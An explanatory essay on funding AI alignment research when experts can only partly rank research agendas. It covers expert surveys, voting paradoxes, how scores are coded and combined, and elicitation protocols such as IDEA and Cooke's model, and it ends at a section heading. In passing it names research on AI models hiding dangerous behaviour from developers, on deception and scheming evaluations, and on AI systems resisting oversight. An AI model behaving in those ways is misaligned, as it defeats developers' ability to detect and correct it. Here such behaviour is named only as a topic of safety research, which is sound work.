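# Prioritizing AI alignment research when experts can only partly rank it

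## Research agendas, expert judgments and incomplete rankings

AI alignment research studies how to build AI systems that follow human intent, avoid harmful side effects and stay under human oversight. Researchers pursue dozens of research agendas, each a line of research with its own problem and approach that a funder can support as a unit. Money, skilled people and computing power are limited, so someone has to decide which agendas get more of them. Whoever decides usually consults experts, who can often say that one agenda is better than another but not by how much, and sometimes cannot compare two agendas at all.

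Four agendas give an idea of the range:

- **Interpretability** researchers take a trained neural network apart and try to work out what its components compute, so that they can predict what the model will do in new situations.
- **Scalable oversight** is the problem of rewarding an AI system correctly for work that people cannot efficiently judge, for example by having two AI systems debate an answer in front of a human.
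- **Evaluations** are tests of what a model can do or tends to do, including whether it could hide dangerous behaviour from its developers.
- **Learning theory** is mathematical work on how the training process shapes a model's behaviour on inputs unlike those it met in training.

The third annual review of technical AI safety by Arb Research lists many more agendas. For most of them it gives a "theory of change" (how the work would lead to safer AI) and a "target case" (how badly the researchers expect things to go). People who improve current models step by step mostly assume that deception is hard for a model and that progress will be smooth, while people who reverse-engineer networks are preparing for the worst case. An expert who compares these two approaches is therefore partly comparing assumptions about the future.

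The borders between agendas are also a matter of convention. The Alignment Project, the British government's funding programme, treats scalable oversight as a subfield of learning theory in its *Learning Theory*, while Arb Research lists the two separately.

### Who has to choose

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. Its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, so a lot of money depends on the judgment of a few people.

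Governments also fund alignment research. The UK's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with a coalition of public bodies, companies and charities. The institute reports in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* that the first round drew more than 800 applications. It shortlisted 101, expert reviewers and a moderation board assessed the full proposals, and 60 projects received grants. The total funding available was £27 million. The Alignment Project has since said it is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants.

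AI companies make the same choice when they assign staff and computing power. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development computing power in the week of 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Management may not decide how a company divides such a share among agendas. Arb Research quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that he very rarely gets to decide what anybody works on, because researchers work on what they want to.

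### Why they ask experts

Funders of alignment research have fewer results to judge by than funders in many other fields. Some agendas aim at AI systems far more capable than people, and nobody can check whether a method works on such systems until they exist, long after a typical project grant ends.

There is also no agreed measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that developers cannot safely test an advanced AI by giving it the chance to do serious harm. Researchers therefore measure proxies, such as a model's honesty on a test, and must judge how much these reveal about the property they care about. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, adds that alignment researchers have to show that failures, including rare ones, are absent, which a good average score does not do.

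The proxies themselves are uneven. The 2026 review *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* found that only 79 of the benchmarks it covered (38%) grounded their definitions or proxies in an established framework, outside regulation or societal standards.

 

Some parts of the field are easier to score. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) deals with ten alignment failures that public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure, so a funder can see whether a method helps with them. The paper describes these measurements as proxies and warns that the results may not carry over to open-ended research. A score on one of these failures also doesn't help a funder choose between, say, interpretability and learning theory.

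Funders consult experts. Open Philanthropy drew up its 2025 list of fundable areas in consultation with technical advisors. Coefficient Giving staff also mentor participants in MATS, a research training programme. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* lists the participants' tasks, which include interviewing outside experts to write up the importance, neglectedness and tractability of possible projects. A few researchers have also surveyed the field about its priorities.

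Funders need expert judgment because feedback on research agendas is lacking, but that lack is also a reason to doubt the experts. Bowkis and colleagues include allocating resources between research directions among the tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. They note that nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, until experiment and new theory forced them to drop it. Alignment researchers may not get an equivalent experiment in time. Expert opinion on agendas is therefore weak evidence, and a funder has good reason to record it carefully, without adding anything the experts did not mean.

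### What an expert can say about two agendas

An ordinal judgment ranks one option above another without specifying how much better it is, as in "evaluations are more promising than interpretability". A cardinal judgment assigns a number whose size is meant to be meaningful, such as a score out of ten, a ratio ("twice as valuable") or a probability.

Converting scores into a ranking loses information about how far apart the items are, so the scores can't be recovered from the ranking. Suppose one reviewer scores evaluations, oversight and interpretability 9, 8 and 2, and another scores them 9, 3 and 2. Both reviewers produce the same ranking, but only the scores show that the first thinks oversight is nearly as good as evaluations, while the second thinks it is little better than interpretability. These differences may not carry real information, since a reviewer can write down an 8 without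 having a definite distance in mind.

Ordinal judgments can themselves be more or less complete. Zhang, Bouadi and Martin (2017), in *Preference fusion and Condorcet's Paradox under uncertainty*, build the possible relations from a single one, "at least as good as", written ⪰. For two agendas *a* and *b*:

- *a* is strictly better than *b* if *a* ⪰ *b* holds and *b* ⪰ *a* does not.
- *a* and *b* tie if both hold.
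- *a* and *b* are incomparable if neither holds.

A tie is a judgment that two agendas are equally good, whereas two agendas are incomparable if there is no judgment about how they compare. A ranking is complete if it has no incomparable pairs, even if it has ties, and partial otherwise. Both kinds are normally transitive, meaning that if *a* is at least as good as *b*, and *b* is at least as good as *c*, then *a* is at least as good as *c*.

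People can sometimes compare options even when they know little about one of them. Zhang and colleagues imagine a man who has never tasted rambutan and has to compare it with an apple. He sees that it looks like a lychee, which he usually likes better than apples, and says he is 80% certain that he prefers the rambutan. His comparison is ordinal, but he attaches a numerical confidence to it. An expert on AI evaluations could answer a question about learning theory in the same way, or could decline to answer.

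Funders also publish partial rankings. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) listed 21 research areas without scores. The funder starred 8 areas that it was especially eager to support, put a dagger on 3 for which it would set a high bar, and left 10 unmarked. These three tiers order 134 of the 210 possible pairs of areas. In the other 76, both areas are in the same tier. Open Philanthropy did not specify whether two starred areas were equally good or merely uncompared. It warned that the list leaned towards areas its evaluators knew and was not meant to pick out the objectively most important ones. The British programme, the Alignment Project, did not rank its areas, and in *Our priority research areas* the organisers ask readers not to take the amount of detail on a subfield as a sign of its importance.

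### How a group ends up with a partial ranking

A group of experts can end up with a partial ranking because its members leave some research agendas unranked. If nobody on a panel knows enough about learning theory to rank it, for example, the panel's ranking won't include it.

A group can also get there when every member has a complete ranking, because the rankings conflict. Take three reviewers:

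- Reviewer A ranks evaluations first, then oversight, then interpretability.
- Reviewer B ranks oversight first, then interpretability, then evaluations.
- Reviewer C ranks interpretability first, then evaluations, then oversight.

Two of the three reviewers put evaluations above oversight, two put oversight above interpretability, and two put interpretability above evaluations. The majority's preferences form a cycle, so the majority has no best agenda, even though each reviewer had a clear and consistent ranking. This is known as the Condorcet paradox.

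A funder can respond by keeping only the comparisons on which everyone agrees. The result is always transitive, but it may contain few comparisons. Here it would contain none, because these three reviewers agree on no pair. Zhang and colleagues instead break each circle by deleting only the comparison for which the evidence is closest to "incomparable".

No voting rule entirely removes the difficulty. Endriss and Grandi (2016) restate the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem in *Graph Aggregation*. Suppose there are at least three options, and a rule must respect every unanimous preference and rank each pair using only the experts' views on that pair. Then the only rule that always produces a complete and transitive ranking is one that copies a single expert.

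Gaps caused by ignorance and gaps caused by disagreement among informed experts look the same in the final ranking, but a funder would deal with them differently. More reading or a new panel member may fill a gap caused by ignorance. Where informed experts disagree, another expert may just add a vote to one side, and it is more useful to find out what the disagreement is about.

### Witnesses and stakeholders

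Experts can disagree because they hold different beliefs about the facts or because they want different things. They act as witnesses when they estimate a fact that is the same for everyone, even if nobody ever learns it, such as whether another £1 million for oversight research would uncover more dangerous behaviour than the same sum for evaluations. They act as stakeholders when they answer a question that depends on their own values, such as how much weight to give a rare catastrophe against frequent minor harms. Two well-informed people can differ on that without either being mistaken.

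Methods that suit witnesses can go wrong with stakeholders. Giving more weight to witnesses who have predicted well makes sense. But if a funder applies the same weights to questions of value, the best forecasters' values count for more than other people's, which their forecasting skill doesn't justify. The reverse mistake is to give every witness one vote, as in an election among stakeholders, because three people who have never read the literature on an agenda can then outvote two who have.

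Agreement also means different things depending on whether experts act as witnesses or stakeholders. Bowkis and colleagues note that human researchers share biases and that studies share assumptions and methods, so their errors tend to be correlated. Five witnesses trained in the same school of thought may therefore provide little more evidence than one. When stakeholders agree on what they want, a shared source for that preference doesn't reduce the number of people who hold it.

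Endriss and Grandi's mathematics shows that one operation can have opposite effects on a group's knowledge and its preferences. They represent a person's knowledge as the set of possibilities that person cannot rule out. Keeping only the possibilities common to everyone pools the group's knowledge, because one member's evidence is enough to eliminate a possibility, so the group may know more than any single member. Applying the same operation to preference rankings keeps only the comparisons on which everyone agrees, so the group can compare no more pairs than its least decided member.

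Alignment experts tend to both forecast research results and judge which failures matter most. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* observes that many of the harms in AI safety debates exist only in relation to competing values and interests. When an expert ranks evaluations above learning theory, the ranking may combine a forecast with a value judgment. A funder who sees only the ranking cannot separate the forecast from the value judgment.

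### Five experts and four agendas

A hypothetical panel of five experts illustrates these distinctions. Experts 1, 2 and 3 rank three of the four agendas described at the start and leave learning theory unranked. Experts 4 and 5 rank all four.

| Expert | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Not placed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | – | Learning theory |
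| 2 | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | – | Learning theory |
| 3 | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | – | Learning theory |
| 4 | Learning theory | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | – |
| 5 | Learning theory | Evaluations | Oversight | Interpretability | – |

The four agendas form six pairs. Experts 4 and 5 compare all six, while experts 1 to 3 compare only the three pairs that do not involve learning theory. Any two experts who compare the same pair agree on it, so the gaps in the panel's rankings come from unanswered comparisons rather than disagreement.

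The blanks should not be read as ties. If expert 1 thought learning theory exactly as good as both evaluations and interpretability, then by transitivity those two would be equally good. But expert 1 ranks evaluations above interpretability, so they cannot both be tied with learning theory. The blanks don't mean last place either, since expert 1 never put learning theory below anything. A funder therefore has to decide how to treat the three experts who gave learning theory no place before using any rule that needs a position for every agenda. One such rule is the Borda count, which gives each option points for its place in each ranking and adds them up.

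## How experts have been asked to rank AI safety research

Experts in real surveys also leave some areas unrated. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical AI safety research into 105 areas and invited 515 researchers to rate them. They describe it as the first study to quantify expert judgment across the whole field. Only 53 researchers (about 10%) responded, and each rated about ten areas on average.

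### The 2025 survey of 105 areas

O'Brien and colleagues took most of their list from a 2024 review of open problems in the safety of large language models, then revised it after talking to about 15 experts. The list goes beyond alignment to include computer security, privacy and fairness. They sorted the areas into 20 categories and invited mainly researchers whose papers were good examples of work in each area.

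The survey ran from December 2024 to March 2025. Respondents picked one or more categories that matched their expertise and read a short description of each area in them. They then said how far they agreed with two statements about the area, from "strongly disagree" (1) to "strongly agree" (5):

- **Importance:** solving the area's core problems and putting the solutions into use would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
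- **Tractability:** about $10 million of additional investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

Respondents could answer "I don't know" or skip an area. In total they made 546 assessments, an average of about five per area.

O'Brien and colleagues averaged the answers to each question and multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score, which can't exceed 25. They dropped 29 areas that had two or fewer ratings on either question and ranked the other 76. These were the top five:

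| Rank | Research area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Emergence and task-specific scaling patterns | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| 2 | Evaluations of weapons risks (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Evaluations of deception, persuasion, scheming and situational awareness | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
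| 4 | Monitoring and oversight of AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 5 | Cyber evaluations | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Research on emergence tries to forecast which new abilities models will gain as developers make them larger.

Evaluations generally ranked high, and theory ranked low, with four areas of deep learning theory coming 68th, 74th, 75th and 76th. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, came 32nd. The survey split up interpretability, so it has no single rank. "Validating and applying interpretability methods" came 13th, and "feature and circuit analysis", the reverse-engineering of networks, came 60th.

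O'Brien and colleagues dropped 29 areas because too few people rated them. These include every area in five categories: fairness, accountability, ethics, privacy, and the safety of systems other than language models. Evaluations of whether AI can automate AI research were also dropped. The survey therefore produced a partial ranking, which covers the other 76 areas.

### How much depends on a few raters

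All three people who rated the importance of the top area gave it a 5. If one of them had answered 4, the area's promise would have fallen from 21.25 to 19.83 and it would have dropped to third place. If one had skipped the question, the area would not have been ranked, because two ratings were too few. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations came second, but if one more person had rated their importance 5 instead of 4, their promise would have risen to 21.67 and they would have come first.

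Six of the top ten areas had only three or four importance ratings each. Respondents chose a category and then rated the areas in it, so the same few people probably rated all three kinds of evaluation in the top five.

Promise scores are steadier for areas with more raters. Sixteen people rated the importance of "detecting and addressing previously unmeasured or latent capabilities", which ranked sixth. If one of them had rated it one point lower, its promise score would have fallen by 0.27, compared with 1.42 for the top area. The 16 also largely agreed, and the area's variance was among the lowest in the survey.

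An average can also hide a split. Seven people rated the importance of feature and circuit analysis on a scale whose midpoint, 3, means "neutral". Their ratings had a mean of 3.43 and a variance of 2.95, which only two sets of seven answers produce: 5, 5, 4, 4, 4, 1, 1 and 5, 5, 5, 4, 2, 2, 1. In both sets, four or five people thought the work important, the other two or three disagreed, and nobody was neutral. A funder who sees only the mean would probably treat the area as mediocre and miss the disagreement.

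The ranking also contains comparisons that no expert made. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate each area separately, and different experts rated different areas. One area may rank above another only because its raters were more generous, since one person's 4 can mean the same as another's 3.

The broad pattern is more reliable than the exact order, since no single rater could have moved deep learning theory from the bottom of the list to the top. But only three people rated each of those four areas, so "experts put little value on theory" is a strong conclusion to draw from their scores. These three had picked the category as one they knew, so their low scores probably don't reflect an outsider's lack of interest.

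O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge most of these limitations. They call the results directional and ask readers to treat the survey as one piece of evidence among many. About half of the respondents who gave their background were academics, and 84% worked in machine learning or computer science, which may have favoured topics popular in those fields. Because the survey was anonymous, the researchers could not check whether respondents favoured their own work. They also note that the $10 million and two-year limits disadvantaged long-term and expensive work, and that respondents suggested 16 research directions missing from the list.

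The published table of the top 15 areas also doesn't match its stated criterion, which is an average of at least 4 on both questions. Exactly 15 areas meet that criterion, but the table lists the 15 with the highest promise scores instead. It therefore includes two areas with a tractability below 4 and omits two that qualify. This is probably why evaluation methodology is 14th in the table but 12th in the accompanying text.

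### What multiplying the scores assumes

O'Brien and colleagues multiply importance by tractability because they think an area has to do well on both. This makes sense if the benefit of research is proportional to progress. Suppose that solving a problem would prevent *V* units of harm and that a $10 million grant would achieve a fraction *p* of the solution. The grant would then prevent *V* × *p* units of harm, which is little if either number is close to zero.

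But the survey measured how strongly people agree that a reduction in risk would be "significant" and that progress would be "significant", rather than *V* or *p*. An expert who is sure that one area would cut the risk by 5% and another by 50% can strongly agree that both reductions are significant and give both areas a 5. Someone who thinks an area has a small chance of preventing most of the harm might answer 2 or 3, even if its expected benefit is larger than that of an area with a 5.

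Multiplying ratings also requires a scale with a true zero. If "strongly disagree" means that an area would do nothing to reduce risk, it should count as 0, which would make the area's promise score 0 too. O'Brien and colleagues count it as 1, so an area that everyone considers useless can still have a promise score of up to 5.

The choice of 1 to 5 is a convention, and coding the same answers as 0 to 4 would be just as reasonable. That changes the order of some areas, as does adding the two averages instead of multiplying them:

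| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product, coded 1–5 | Product, coded 0–4 | Sum, coded 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic understanding and limits of language models' reasoning | 5.00 | 3.50 | 17.50 (12th) | 10.00 (14th) | 8.50 (joint 9th) |
| Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 | 4.00 | 17.50 (13th) | 10.13 (12th) | 8.38 (13th) |
| Evaluation methodology and metrics | 4.14 | 4.20 | 17.40 (14th) | 10.06 (13th) | 8.34 (14th) |

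With the 0 to 4 coding, evaluation methodology overtakes mechanistic understanding. If *I* and *T* are an area's two original averages, its new product is (*I* − 1)(*T* − 1) = *IT* − (*I* + *T*) + 1, so the product falls by the sum of the averages minus 1. When two areas have similar products, the one with the more uneven averages has the larger sum, so its product falls more. Mechanistic understanding has the most uneven averages of the three areas, at 5.00 and 3.50.

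The top eleven areas keep their order under the 0 to 4 coding, so the effect on this survey is modest. The choice of coding matters most near a funding cutoff. With the same expert answers, a funder with money for 12 areas would include mechanistic understanding under one coding and leave it out under the other.

Averaging experts' scores before multiplying them can also inflate the result. Suppose one expert gives an area 5 for importance and 1 for tractability, and another gives it 1 and 5. Each expert's own product is 5, so both consider the area a poor choice. But the average for each criterion is 3, which makes the combined score 9, almost twice either expert's own.

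A funder could avoid choosing a formula to combine importance and tractability by ranking one area above another only if its average is higher on one and at least as high on the other. This rule orders seven of the ten pairs in the top five. It doesn't produce a single winner, because emergence has a higher average for importance and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations have a higher average for tractability. The rule still relies on averages from three or four people, but it doesn't depend on where the scale starts or how the two questions are weighted.

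A single score also hides information that a large funder would want. "Access control and interface hardening", which protects a model's weights from theft, and "building verifiable and robust AI architectures" both have a promise score of 13.06. Access control averaged 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability, while verifiable architectures averaged 3.92 and 3.33. Raters considered access control very important but doubted that $10 million would achieve much. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for areas like this.

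### Giving the top score more weight

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) also used a five-point scale but didn't treat its steps as equal. The researchers interviewed five experts to draw up a first list of projects, then held a workshop where 14 people from industry, government and civil society added to the list and rated the projects' importance. The final list had 68 projects. Before averaging the ratings, the researchers converted scores of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100. They based these values on the descriptions of each score that participants had seen.

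Unlike an agreement scale, this scale lets raters say that a project would do harm, because the lowest answer counts against it. That would have been useful in the 2025 survey, where one respondent worried that research on emergence could also speed up dangerous capabilities. The scale also allows for the best projects being many times as valuable as good ones.

The drawback of this conversion is that the top score largely determines the ranking. Suppose ten experts all give one project a 4, while another project gets two 5s and eight 3s. On the original scale, the first project wins with an average of 4.0 to 3.4. After the conversion, the second wins by 20.8 to 10. Whether the second ranking is right depends on whether the two experts who gave 5s meant "ten times as important as a 4".

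The conversion also makes the order sensitive to individual raters. A national strategy to deter other countries from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first for importance, with an average of 46.89, and research on using AI to write more secure code ranked fifth, with 41.00. With 14 or fewer raters, one person changing a 4 to a 5 raises a project's average by at least 6.4 points, more than the gap between first and fifth place. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that the conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

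They calculated cost-effectiveness separately:

cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

Seven other experts estimated the effort each project would take, and two researchers searched for existing efforts. The "+1" in the formula stands for the new project. If three organisations already work on a problem, the formula assigns a quarter of the value to a fourth. This is a crude measure of neglect because it treats large and small programmes alike, but the 2025 survey had no separate measure of neglect.

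Ranking the projects by importance and by cost-effectiveness gives very different lists, so a funder asking these experts for a ranking would have to specify which measure to use. Only one project, protocols for auditing the security of AI companies and systems, scored in the top ten on both. The most cost-effective project, an online collection of security guidance, scored 2.29 for cost-effectiveness but only 8.75 for importance. The deterrence strategy scored 0.18 for cost-effectiveness.

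Most of the agenda is about protecting AI systems from attackers and is only loosely related to alignment, although some projects concern the control of AI agents. Several of its authors disclose that they work for companies that sell related services. Both the agenda and the 2025 survey cover confidential computing, which uses special hardware to protect a model while it runs. The workshop ranked confidential computing fourth for importance, but its cost-effectiveness was just 0.02. O'Brien and colleagues' raters gave it 4.57 for importance and 3.43 for tractability. Both groups considered it important and hard, which is some evidence that such ratings reflect more than the design of one survey.

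### Asking for more or less than now

Funders are usually adjusting an existing allocation, so it makes sense to ask experts how it should change. The organisers of a February 2026 summit on existential risk (the risk of human extinction or permanent disempowerment) asked attendees whether the people working on such risks should put more or fewer resources into each of several problems "on the current margin". Attendees answered on a scale from "much less" (−2) to "much more" (+2), and 59 agreed to make their answers public.

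Attendees most wanted more work on people using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. The average answer was +0.78, and 43 of the 59 chose "more" or "much more". The average was −0.14 for takeover by misaligned AI, which alignment research tries to prevent. This doesn't mean that attendees considered misaligned AI a minor risk, since someone can think it the greatest risk and still believe that it already gets too large a share of the money.

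Attendees were again divided in a way the average didn't show. Those who expected AI capable of doing most jobs by 2032 leaned towards spending more on addressing misaligned AI, while those who expected it later leaned towards spending less. Part of the disagreement was therefore about when powerful AI will arrive, so a funder with its own view on that could give more weight to one group's answers.

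One critic also suspected that attendees interpreted the question differently, with some assuming a growing budget and answering "more" for nearly everything, and others assuming a fixed budget, in which more for one problem means less for another. If so, a −1 from someone assuming a fixed budget and a 0 from someone assuming a growing one could express the same opinion. The organisers could have prevented this by stating a sum, as O'Brien and colleagues did with $10 million.

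Attendees were also asked to choose, from 14 fields, up to three that most needed significantly more resources. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by 15% of the 58 people who answered. Limiting the number of picks forces people to choose between fields, which a five-point scale doesn't, but it gives no information about the fields they leave out. If all 58 had considered technical research the fourth most deserving field, it would have received no votes. Technical safety research was also listed as a single option, so the answers can't help a funder choose between interpretability and evaluations.

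### Asking for probabilities

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a larger survey, asked for probabilities instead of agreement. It questioned 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. It used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers.

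The experts divided their probability for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). These probabilities show when two risks have the same average severity but different chances of catastrophe. "Dangerous capabilities" and "competitive dynamics" (developers racing each other and releasing unsafe systems) both had an average severity of 3.49 out of 5, but the experts gave dangerous capabilities a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%) and competitive dynamics a 16.6% chance (12.0% to 21.6%). A funder who cares mainly about catastrophes would treat the two risks differently, though with some caution because the intervals overlap.

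But the experts ranked risks, not research. A grave risk can be a poor target for research if nobody has a promising approach to it or if the obstacle is political. To turn this ranking into a list of agendas, a funder would need to know how much each agenda would reduce each risk, which Saeri and colleagues didn't ask.

### Naming priorities without a full order

Some groups of experts name priorities without scoring them. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries. A committee of eight wrote a draft and revised it over several rounds of comments, looking for points on which most participants agreed. The final version sorts research into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release, and describes many topics in each group but doesn't rank them.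 The lack of a ranking probably made agreement easier, since participants could accept the list without accepting that their own topic mattered less than someone else's. A funder can therefore use the document to see which topics are considered priorities, but not to choose between them.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes a little further. Its contributors single out three priorities as critical in light of the past year:

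- preventing misuse of AI and making society more resilient to it
- making models with publicly downloadable weights safer
- finding evaluations and methods that still work when an AI system resists oversight

They don't rank these three against each other, so the result resembles a two-tier order. They also call for research on how to verify oversight when developers hand it over to AI systems, because companies now automate much of their own safety work. In the 2025 survey, evaluations of automated AI research had too few ratings to get a rank, but this didn't mean the subject was unimportant.

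AI companies have also published research priorities, and the 2025 Singapore document cites texts by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI among the "research prioritisation frameworks" it draws on. To check whether a company follows its published priorities, an outsider would also need to know how it divides its staff and computing power.

Open Philanthropy's 2025 call for proposals shows how a funder can use a rough ranking without saying how much better a starred area is than an unmarked one. The call starred some research areas, marked others with a dagger, and left the rest unmarked. The funder encouraged applicants to choose a starred area if they could and to avoid the daggered ones, so the tiers influenced which proposals arrived, but they didn't determine how much money each area would get. The funder expected to spend about $40 million over five months. Applicants first sent a 300-word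 summary, and the funder then decided on individual grants, typically between $50,000 and $5 million, after looking at the plans and budgets.

The call and the 2025 survey disagree about at least one pair of similar topics. Open Philanthropy placed the search for features inside existing models above designing more transparent model architectures, marking only the latter with a dagger. In the survey, training models to be easier to interpret came 27th, and feature and circuit analysis came 60th. The topics don't match exactly, and the survey's order is based on five importance ratings for one area and seven for the other. Those seven raters split into supporters and opponents, so a different handful of experts could easily have reversed the order.

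## The case for numerical estimates

A funder with £10 million who knows only that experts prefer evaluations to learning theory still has to decide how much to give to each. People who want experts to state numbers argue that if the experts don't judge these amounts, the funder will, probably in private and with less knowledge of the research.

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, makes a similar case for its cross-cause fund, which compares individual projects in different fields instead of first giving each field a fixed budget. It argues that a decision-maker's view of a whole field can overshadow the merits of a project in it, and that budgets based on past or average cost-effectiveness go out of date as the value of further funding changes. An alignment funder who thinks little of interpretability might likewise pass over an unusually good interpretability project, and an estimate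 for that project would make the mistake easier to notice.

Numerical estimates also let other people check an expert's accuracy. Suppose one expert says that a new debate method will "probably" beat an existing method within a year, and another gives it an 80% chance. If the new method fails, the first expert can reply that "probably" left room for failure. The second expert's forecast can be graded, for example with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't). The forecast scores 0.04 if the method succeeds and 0.64 if it fails, where lower is better. One failure proves little, since 80% forecasts should fail one time in five, but the average score over several dozen forecasts is good evidence of an expert's skill.

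Supporters of numerical estimates generally favour structured expert judgment, a family of formal protocols for collecting, checking and combining estimates, over an expert's first guess. Alignment funders usually have too little data to estimate a quantity directly. *The PHEM-B toolbox of methods for incorporating the influences on Behaviour*, a guide for people who build public health models, recommends such protocols to reduce bias in that situation.

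### Delphi and IDEA

In a Delphi study, such as the AI risk survey by Saeri and colleagues, participants answer anonymously in rounds, and the organisers combine the final answers mathematically, for example by averaging them. Anonymity makes it harder for junior participants to defer to famous ones.

The IDEA protocol, short for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate", is a newer version of Delphi with a proper discussion in the middle:

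1. Each expert studies the question and privately gives a first estimate.
2. The experts see one another's estimates without names, then discuss their evidence and their reasons for differing.
3. Each expert privately gives a second estimate.
4. The organisers combine the second estimates with a formula.

IDEA doesn't require the experts to agree at the end. It differs in this from the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, another common protocol, in which the group reaches a consensus through discussion.

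When the question is about a quantity, IDEA organisers usually ask for the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value, a best guess, and the expert's confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. Suppose they ask how many of 60 funded alignment projects will release usable code within two years. One expert gives a range of 20 to 50 and a best guess of 30, with 60% confidence. To compare this with other experts' answers, the organisers can stretch the range to 90% confidence by multiplying each limit's distance from the best guess by 90/60. The lower limit becomes 30 − 10 × 1.5 = 15 and the upper limit becomes 30 + 20 × 1.5 = 60. This is a rough convention, but it keeps people from reading a 60% range as if it were a 90% range.

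*Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used IDEA for a task similar to ranking research agendas. Participants proposed emerging issues, scored them privately, discussed them and scored them again, and the organisers chose not to seek consensus. IDEA also lets experts take part when they know only part of a field. For *The bii4africa dataset of faunal and floral population intactness estimates*, which covers African wildlife and plants, experts could estimate every combination of species group and land use or just those they knew about. An alignment expert could likewise give estimates for evaluations but not for learning theory.

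Some evidence suggests that these procedures improve estimates. Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018) write in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol* that structured approaches can improve judgments in natural resource management, though people in that field still mostly use informal methods. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop IDEA, reports that groups using it accurately predicted which research findings would replicate. That task is closer to prioritizing alignment research than estimating wildlife counts is, because participants had to judge the quality of research. But a replication attempt gives an answer fairly soon, which an alignment agenda often doesn't.

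### Cooke's classical model

Delphi and IDEA normally give every expert equal weight. The classical model, devised by the mathematician Roger Cooke, gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions. The organisers know the answers to these questions, or will know them soon, but the experts don't.

For each test question, an expert gives three values that the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four intervals, with probabilities of 5%, 45%, 45% and 5%. Over 20 questions, the truth should therefore land in the four intervals about 1, 9, 9 and 1 times.

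The calibration score measures how well the actual counts fit this pattern. (Calibration here is about whether an expert's probabilities match the facts, not about how generously a rater uses a five-point scale.) If *p* stands for the four expected shares, *s* for the observed shares and *N* for the number of questions, the organisers first calculate

I(*s*, *p*) = Σ *s*ᵢ ln(*s*ᵢ / *p*ᵢ)

This is zero for a perfect fit and grows as the fit gets worse. The calibration score is the approximate probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance, which the organisers find by comparing 2*N* × I(*s*, *p*) with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Here are three imaginary experts:

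| Expert | Truth below the 5% value | Between 5% and 50% | Between 50% and 95% | Above the 95% value | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 3 | 7 | 8 | 2 | 0.27 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

Expert A's 90% ranges missed the true value five times when about two misses were expected, which could easily be bad luck. Expert B's missed ten times, which is very unlikely if B's ranges really contain the true value 90% of the time.

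An expert could get a good calibration score with ranges too wide to be useful, so the model also has an information score, which measures how concentrated the expert's probabilities are compared with spreading them evenly over all plausible answers. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and the organisers can give zero weight to anyone whose calibration score falls below a cutoff. Calibration scores vary much more than information scores, so they largely determine the weights. Even if B's information score were three times A's, B would get only about 0.2% of the weight in a panel of two.

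Finally, the organisers mix the experts' probability distributions for the questions they actually care about, in proportion to these weights.

### Whether the weights help

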